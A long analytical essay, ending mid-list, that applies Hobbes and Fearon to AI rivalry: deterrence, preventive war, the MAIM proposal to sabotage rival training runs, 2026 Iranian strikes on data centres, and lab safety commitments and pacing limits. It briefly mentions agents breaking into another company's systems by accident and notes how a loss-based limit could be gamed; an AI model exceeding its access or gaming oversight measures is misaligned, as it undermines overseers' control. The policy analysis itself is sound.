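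Deterrence has made anarchy among states bearable so far, but it may eventually fail. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet test. If it were 3%, the chance would have been about 10%. Avoiding nuclear war for that long is therefore decent evidence against a risk of 3% a year but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%, and even a 1% risk would make nuclear war more likely than not within 70 years.

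### Whether AI could kill a state at a blow

This reply would fail if AI could take away a state's power to retaliate. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could do this by force or by hacking. A cyberattack would probably disable a country's command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the country's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered.

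Fearon uses North Korea to show how much an attacker would have to overcome. It has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, and before nuclear weapons it would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless another great power was its ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the stronger side. An economy made enormous by AI would therefore help a state a good deal in a conflict without nuclear weapons, but much less in a conflict between nuclear powers.

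If Fearon is wrong and one state learns to disarm the others, it could rule them. Hobbes says in chapter 31 that if anyone had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else by it. Bull observes that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to resist a conqueror who can protect them when their own government can't. AI would then have ended the anarchy by creating an empire, which many people might find worse.

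Two states would be in the real equivalent of Hobbes's state of nature if each could disarm the other. Either could then be destroyed in a single attack, and whichever struck first would be safe. This seems less likely than a one-sided advantage, because AI would have to give both states the means to prevent retaliation at about the same time, but it would remove most of what has made nuclear anarchy bearable.

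AI also affects Spinoza's point about sleep. Automated systems can watch a border or a network all night, which helps the defender. But a state that keeps constant watch can still respond too slowly. If an attack by AI agents takes minutes and a cabinet needs an hour to meet, the attack is over before the government can reconsider, and war is a single blow rather than the series Clausewitz described. A government might respond by letting its own AI systems retaliate, which would leave even less time to correct a mistake.

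Spying may also become less useful to states. Hobbes's sovereigns could count a neighbour's garrisons, but a laboratory can keep its best model private for months. AI will help spies too, so the overall effect is unclear.

A state can be destroyed from within as well as by conquest. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man whose sickness is sedition and whose death is civil war. AI may be better suited to causing sedition and civil war than to destroying submarines. Fearon expects it to help individuals and small groups run influence campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for governments and citizens to act together. He thinks this is already happening without much help from AI. But no AI-run campaign has brought down a government yet, and a campaign that takes years gives a state time to respond.

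### Slow diffusion

Some scholars think AI will change military power too slowly to threaten a state with sudden destruction. Fearon imagines an AI system that works out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly. A country would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small decisions and train an army to use the drones, and people would disagree about how to do it. The advantage may go to the country that is best at reorganising its arms industry, an ability that depends more on its government than on its AI.

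In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric power. If AI spreads at a similar speed, rivals will see each other's strength grow and have time to respond.

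Fearon also thinks AI could favour defenders. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, so better surveillance and targeting would probably hurt them more. And if each side feared the other had hacked its systems, neither could be confident that a complicated invasion would work. He calls this a mild force for peace.

On the other side, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation list the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" among the hard security problems that AGI could cause. Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he expects this to make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier.

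The case for slow diffusion is about how fast institutions change, so the rapid improvement in models since then doesn't refute it. But the case is much stronger for drones than for hacking, because a new hacking capability needs no factory and can spread as fast as a file. The most sudden dangers from AI are therefore likely to come through computer networks. Attacks on those networks could be very destructive, but most countries could recover, as Clausewitz expected states to recover from defeat.

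### Strong states and prosperous subjects

Hobbes's own reason for thinking anarchy among states bearable was that sovereigns protect their subjects' industry, and they also have a selfish motive to do so. In chapter 30 he writes that the good of the sovereign can't be separated from the good of the people, because "it is a weak sovereign that has weak subjects". He describes taxes as the wages that subjects pay to those who defend them while they work.

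The rivalry between the United States and China has so far gone as Hobbes would predict, in that industry has continued in both countries. By official figures, China's economy grew by 5% in both 2024 and 2025 despite American controls on advanced chips, and its trade surplus reached a record of more than $1 trillion in 2025. In the United States, the rivalry has coincided with enormous investment in data centres. New export rules in April 2025 led the chipmaker Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge, but it still had sales of about $44 billion that quarter.

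Prosperity shows that the rivals haven't fought yet and that preparing to fight hasn't ruined them, but it is not strong evidence that the peace will last. European industry also flourished until the First World War began in the summer of 1914.

AI might weaken the sovereign's motive to protect its subjects' industry. Governments have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a state whose revenue and security came mostly from AI would have less reason to care what happened to its citizens. Hobbes's claim about weak subjects would then no longer be true, because such a state could be strong while its subjects were poor.

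This worry is serious, though it is about the future. Today's AI companies depend on customers with money to spend and on hundreds of thousands of people who build chips, power lines and data centres. A government that impoverished its people now would also lose the income that pays for AI. The argument gets stronger as AI replaces more of this work, and it holds without a war or even a hostile neighbour.

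AI has also already changed the relation between industry and arms. Hobbes described guns on the frontier protecting the industry behind it, but AI used in industry can itself be a weapon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A data centre that helps a country's hospitals and factories could also help its hackers, so a rival may see ordinary economic growth as preparation for war.

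American chip controls are meant to limit China's military power, but they also deny chips to Chinese companies that make shopping assistants and medical software. Bull's imaginary states had a similar problem with their police. A police force poses little threat to a foreign army, though, while advanced AI may pose a greater one.

States are also less self-sufficient in AI. No country makes the most advanced chips alone, and even Taiwan's factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so neither power can protect its AI industry just by guarding its own borders. In this respect, they are a little more like Hobbes's farmer, whose livelihood depends on what his neighbours do.

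## First strikes: whether a state has reason to attack before it is overtaken

Hobbes's word "anticipation" covers two decisions that political scientists now distinguish. A state pre-empts if it strikes because it believes an enemy is about to attack. It acts preventively if it expects no attack soon but strikes because it believes a rival will later be too strong to resist.

The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of prevention. The invasion aimed to keep Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, but Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. A government that acts preventively relies on a forecast, without the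 tanks and aircraft that a pre-empting government can point to.

Hobbes's anticipation is mostly preventive, since his invader masters even people who have no plans to attack him.

### Promises that a rising power cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so two sensible states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes don't. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and therefore disagree about who would win. Or they may agree about who would win and still fight, because one of them can't be trusted to keep the settlement.

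Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't solve this, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 0.6, so each state wants at least 0.6 in return for staying at peace, and there isn't enough to go round. If war costs each of them 0.3, each wants only 0.4 and they can settle. No peaceful division will hold if

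chance of winning by attacking first − chance of winning if attacked first > combined cost of war

Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought states more commonly went to war to avoid being overtaken, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive one.

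In a preventive war, the problem is that one state cannot rely on the other's promise about the future. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, so having all of it forever is worth 10. One state is declining, with a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and fighting reduces its total by 0.5.

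- If it fights now, it expects 4.5, which is half of 10 minus the cost.
- If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.5 to it, so it would then accept 0.05 a year rather than fight. Even if the rising state gives it everything this year, the total comes to 1.45.

The state about to be overtaken therefore attacks, even though both states would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, to war. The rising state would promise that split today, but next year it will be strong enough to demand more, and nobody can stop it from doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

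Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, and not necessarily an attack. Neither state misunderstands the other's motives, so this is a harder problem than Hobbes's diffidence, which better information might at least reduce. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind pre-emption and prevention. In both cases, power can shift quickly and by a large amount.

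### Why AI is mainly a case of prevention

Nobody has a superintelligence to attack with, so a state that struck a rival's AI project today would be responding to what the rival might be able to do in a few years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem especially dangerous, although it calls the resulting war pre-emptive rather than preventive.

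If American companies are the first to automate AI research, China has more reason than the United States to worry about losing ground. But the shift in power would have to be large and sudden to give China a reason to attack first. For years, American models have been several months ahead of Chinese ones, and no one has shown that this lead would change who won a war.

The damage from war matters even more. In the example above, the declining state attacks only if war would do it less than 4 in damage, or 40% of everything at stake. The damage from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed the value of everything they were quarrelling about, so a declining state would usually do better to give way. It might still attack if it expected its rival to destroy it, or if it could find a way to attack that would do it much less damage.

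### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think sabotage is that cheaper way. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals can't trust it not to do so, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. Its rivals can see such a project coming and are able to disable it.
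4. They will therefore sabotage it before it succeeds.
5. Every state knows this, so none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could begin with spying, then escalate to covert tampering with a training run, cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally missiles. To keep the threat from accidentally causing a war, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that run chatbots.

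MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but only loosely resembles it. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to break a rival's project before the project can do any harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this "AI preemption" and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though strictly speaking both are prevention rather than preemption.

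If MAIM worked, it would partly solve Fearon's problem. Rivals would no longer need to trust a rising state, because they could destroy the source of its new strength at any time. But they would have to keep that ability, and use it without starting the war they wanted to avoid.

The idea of bombing data centres to stop superintelligence is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an international agreement whose members would be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says such a plan has to assume that there is some level of progress that other countries can detect and can interrupt early enough to matter.

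### Whether rivals could see a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold doubts the first half of that assumption. He argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm, which could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and had needed much less computing power than they expected.

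A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and bomb a project that threatened nobody, or it might miss a real breakthrough. If it thinks missing one would be fatal, it will accept many false alarms. Arnold adds that work may be divided among many laboratories and that rivals may spread false information about their progress. Spying is ambiguous too, because an agent who watches a laboratory can also steal from it.

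He describes how this could turn prevention into pre-emption. Each side thinks that appearing close to superintelligence will lead the other to attack, so it considers attacking first and knows that the other is considering the same thing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already watch foreign laboratories, and governments would be tempted to sabotage them even if nobody had named the policy. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a set of precautions, but it makes MAIM much less appealing as a prediction. Rivals that can't see each other's progress won't reliably deter each other, and they may well attack.

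### Where the line is

A threat works better if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect this to take months or years, and that inspections could allow an earlier line with a wider margin.

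They also say the line does not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

The analogy is limited because everyone can recognise a blackout, whereas a company might hand its research to AI one task at a time, with no single day on which it crossed the line. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 thought that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. If the employees were right, rival governments already needed to have agreed on a line, and there is no public sign that they had.

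### Hiding, burying and spreading data centres

Governments that fear sabotage could protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, since the largest sites use too much power and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They also think that a state that protected its sites and refused all inspections would reveal its intentions to its rivals.

Their opponents worry that attacks would simply drive development into hiding, and this worry has a precedent. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to build a bomb.

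Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking. They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers put missiles in silos and submarines so that neither could hope to disarm the other.

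Protecting data centres could discourage an attack or provoke one, and there are good arguments for both views. Which is right depends on whether superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals. If it wouldn't, an AI industry that can withstand attack threatens nobody and gives rivals less reason to strike. If it would, the protection shields the project that rivals fear, and they may attack before construction is finished.

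### Whether the threat would deter, or just cause a fight

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state might continue its AI programme even if it believed a threat to sabotage it. Stopping would mean giving up the programme, and sabotage could do no worse than destroy it. The state may therefore prefer to continue even if it has only a one-in-five chance of escaping sabotage.

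The best answer is to ask a state to give up much less than its whole programme. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying the threat to the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, so that a state risks losing its ordinary AI industry only if it uses them. This gives the state a reason to comply, but it requires the clear line and good intelligence that the other critics doubt.

Rehman and colleagues also worry about attacks based on bad information and about escalation. A government whose data centre has burned down may not accept that its rival acted in self-defence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since sabotage disrupts a training run whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. That is true of the sabotage, but the victim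 could still retaliate against the wrong country.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project: make it likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or reward the rival for holding back. Doubt about who carried out an attack mainly weakens the threat of punishment. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of relying on threats of preventive war.

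MAIM's supporters are probably right that a government facing a rival's runaway AI would consider sabotage. But the comparison with Iran has become less reassuring, because five months after Hendrycks and Khoja made it, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran retaliated partly by attacking data centres.

### What states have done by December 2026

Export controls are the clearest case of a state trying to prevent a rival's rise in AI, and they involve no force. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The Biden administration tightened the rules a year later.

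The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

Fearon notes that a rising power can have reason to give away some of its new strength, so that its rivals have less cause to attack. European states used to do this with territory, a practice called compensation. Selling chips to China might have a little of the same effect, though the administration had other reasons for allowing the sales.

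Export controls can slow a rival, but they don't disable the chips it already has, and the rival can impose controls of its own. In October 2025 China announced broad restrictions on rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi reached a truce.

The evidence for espionage is also fairly good. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's secrets, and in 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malware to its employees, without success. But suspicion can be wrong. When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, the company concluded that he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

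Stealing a rival's secrets helps the thief catch up but leaves the victim's project running, so it is not a first strike. A thief could use the same access to strike first by corrupting a training run. The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. No similar attack on a frontier AI project is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because good sabotage could look like an ordinary fault and a company might not want to admit that it had been attacked.

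Physical attacks on data centres, on the other hand, did begin in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the main events after that were these:

- **1 March:** Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's confirmation.
- **1 April:** Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain. The country's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).
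- **2 April:** Iran said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. China Daily (2026) reports that Dubai's government called this false.
- **21 July:** Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain, in return for an alleged American strike on an unfinished nuclear plant. Amazon had already moved its operations elsewhere, according to Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.
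- **Early August:** A CNN report, carried in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), counted at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked. One was a bank's data centre in Tehran, according to Phoenix Television.

The damage on 1 March is beyond doubt, but some of the later claims rest mainly on Iranian statements. Iran said it wanted to expose the sites' role in supporting enemy forces, though the purpose of the strikes is less certain than the damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military used Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, but outsiders do not know whether the strikes affected that use.

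RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests three likely motives for Iran's strikes: to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to weaken or learn about military computing, and to disrupt daily life. Stopping someone from building a more powerful AI is not among them. Iran was already at war, and it has no frontier developer that would gain from a delay.

On 30 November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that if the United States resumed its strikes, Iran would target American-linked AI data centres in the region and cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, quotes him as saying that "this time" Iran would hit AI sites too, and describes the earlier targets as ordinary data centres. Even this explicit threat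 against AI is meant to deter American strikes, and Iran would presumably leave the data centres alone if the United States did not resume them.

The strikes do support one premise of MAIM, that data centres are easy to damage. An attacker can shut one down by destroying its cooling equipment, without touching the chips. Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). But Amazon could tell its customers to move their work to other regions. A large training run would be harder to move, since it needs many thousands of chips close together.

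Owners will also adapt. According to a Reuters report relayed by the *Global Times* (2026), the Emirates are considering smaller, scattered sites with air defences and underground protection. If other countries do the same, the vulnerability that MAIM depends on may not last.

### What companies can do to each other

A company has no equivalent of a disarming strike. If it releases a model early, it may take customers and press attention from a rival, but the rival can then release its own. An exclusive contract keeps a customer or supplier away from the rival for a few years. Hiring away a small rival's best researchers can hurt it badly, as Google's deal with Windsurf did, but a large rival can replace them.

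Cutting off something a rival needs comes closer to a first strike. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. In August it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week later. The companies that rent computing power to Anthropic could do more harm by cutting off its supply, but they would lose a huge customer, reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic and face a lawsuit.

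An attack that disabled a rival would involve breaking into its systems, corrupting its models or burning down its buildings. These are crimes, and an executive who ordered one would risk prison. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face's systems, but by accident. A company can also master a rival, in a sense, by buying it, but the owners must agree and be paid, and competition authorities must allow it.

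### Why racing is a poor substitute for anticipation

Hobbes's anticipation makes a person safer by taking away a neighbour's power to hurt him. Developers who can't attack their rivals try to outrun them instead, which leaves that power intact, though they often talk as if it served the same purpose. The rival keeps its researchers, its chips and, if it is a state, its missiles, and may reach the same capability a few months later.

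Racing can make a state less safe. In Fearon's model, a rival attacks because it sees the other side growing stronger and expects to be at its mercy. A state that races therefore gives its rival a motive for a preventive attack while the rival is still able to carry one out. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about the race to superintelligence.

Racing could serve as what Hobbes called anticipation, subduing others before they can attack, only if it produced a system that could disarm everyone else and the winner used it. Until then, the leader would be no safer than before, and in the last months of the race its rivals would have more reason to attack than ever before.

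## Covenants without the sword: promises among developers that nobody enforces

A developer that can't disarm its rivals or be sure of outpacing them could agree with them to slow down. Hobbes thought such an agreement was close to worthless unless somebody could enforce it. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, so his claim can now be tested against their record.

### Why words are not enough

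In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls a mutual exchange of rights a contract. If a buyer pays cash and takes the goods home, neither side has to trust the other. In a covenant, at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. If both are to perform later and no common power stands over them, the covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to hold back ambition, greed and anger. Hobbes repeats the point in chapter 17, where he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

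Fear excuses breaking a promise only if it comes from something that happened after the promise, such as a new sign that the other side won't perform. Someone who already knew his neighbour was a thief when he promised can't back out for that reason.

Hobbes also rejects the view, which he attributes to a character he calls the Fool, that people should break their promises whenever it benefits them. His reply covers cases where the other side has already kept its side of the agreement. He argues that nobody survives a war of all against all without allies, and that someone who openly cheats his helpers can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him. Since he can't plan on their mistakes, cheating isn't sensible even if he gets lucky and prospers.

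The Fool is harder to answer when cheating would put him beyond everyone else's power, as seizing a crown might. Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed at this, and that others would learn from his success to try the same. This may be right about rebels, but it is less convincing about a developer that believes it is months away from an AI so powerful that it would no longer need allies. An agreement to slow down would matter most at that point.

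### Promises to governments and the public

Most of the AI companies' promises are not covenants with their rivals. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed a year later. OpenAI didn't make its promises in return for Google's, so if Google broke its promises, that wouldn't excuse OpenAI from keeping its own.

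Hobbes thought that a bare promise of a future gift isn't binding, but that a promise is binding if the promiser has already received something for it. The companies arguably had received something, since signing earned them goodwill in Washington and may have made legislation seem less urgent.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

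Companies scored nothing for promises they kept without publishing evidence. They have good reason to keep quiet about their security, so the figure for model weights probably overstates their failure. The method can also make companies look better than they should, because it gives them credit for things they would have done anyway. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so it is hard to tell whether they changed much.

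The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This fits Hobbes's claim that people keep their promises to stay in good standing with their allies. But the commitments also suited those companies best, since some of the others hardly develop models of their own.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a much stronger promise, and a few others joined later. Each would publish a framework defining what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

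By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

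These grades measure what the documents commit companies to, not how the companies behave, and a young industry will naturally look bad next to aviation. The vague wording is more worrying. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" about important steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that hasn't said how much risk is too much can hardly break a promise to stay below that level. Vague commitments also weaken laws, such as California's, that punish companies for breaking their own plans.

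### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy allowed it to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

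An October 2024 revision of Anthropic's safety policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, but said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adherence to its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

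Clauses like these make a promise to the public more like a covenant between rivals, with the weakness Hobbes described. Each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short, and if one does, all the others may relax. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model without adequate safety measures in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. In its new policy, the company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also cited slow progress by governments, and security standards that no company could meet without help. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was leading the race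 and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

So rivals' conduct was a stated reason for the most important revision, but not for every change. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier commitments by AI companies had weakened without clear justification.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Hobbes makes nearly the same distinction in chapter 15, where the laws of nature always oblige people to want peace but oblige them to act peacefully only when others will too.

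Hobbes's rule that only a new fear can void a covenant is less favorable to Anthropic. The company knew in 2023 that it had ambitious rivals, and it made the promise anyway. It had hoped that governments would legislate and that other companies would accept equally firm limits, but later they mostly didn't. The disappointment was real but foreseeable, and a promise to pause is of little use if ordinary competition can cancel it.

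In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and Hobbes held that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". Anthropic and Google have both overtaken OpenAI at times, and OpenAI still competes with them.

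### The proposals of autumn 2026

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
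2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with evaluators. In Hobbes's terms it performed first, but it took little risk. Evaluators may find embarrassing problems, but working with them doesn't give a rival a lead of several months.

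In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. One idea is that a developer whose new model is much stronger than the last should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build successors. This would give people time to find faults in the model before it passes them on.

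He wants a law because a company that waited alone could easily lose its place. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the best models gain two to three and a half points in 60 to 90 days, roughly three or four times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September. If the law made all the companies wait, their order could stay the same, although Chinese developers would catch up a little unless they waited too.

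On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed starting with an agreement among laboratories to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a reason to limit superintelligence while continuing to build smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

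Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. If all the laboratories meant this, each would hold back whatever the others did, so none would need an agreement to keep control of its AI. They would need one only to avoid losing business. OpenAI does argue that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from being left behind, which is the risk Hobbes saw for whoever performs first.

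OpenAI's position isn't entirely consistent, though. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, but OpenAI's April 2025 clause allowed for that.

### Whether anyone could tell that a limit had been crossed

Hobbes separates disputes about whether someone did something from disputes about whether it was wrong. A pacing agreement needs a way to settle both, and the most detailed proposal for settling the factual disputes is to use perplexity.

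A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its score on a text is

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

so lower is better. Developers call nearly the same quantity pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers set common limits based on this and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

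He also published OpenAI's own scores, which have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. With natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.99 typically gives the right token a 37% chance, and one that scores 0.8 gives it 45%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the score had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one, so a limit that looked distant last year could now be close.

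Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This small exchange suggests a way around Hobbes's problem. If rivals divide a bargain into small enough steps, whoever goes first risks little and soon finds out whether the other will follow.

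Kaplan wants shared measures but doubts that this one alone is enough to base a limit on. He raised three objections, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

- Perplexity misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and is less capable, at 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
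- A company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Cheating would cost almost nothing.
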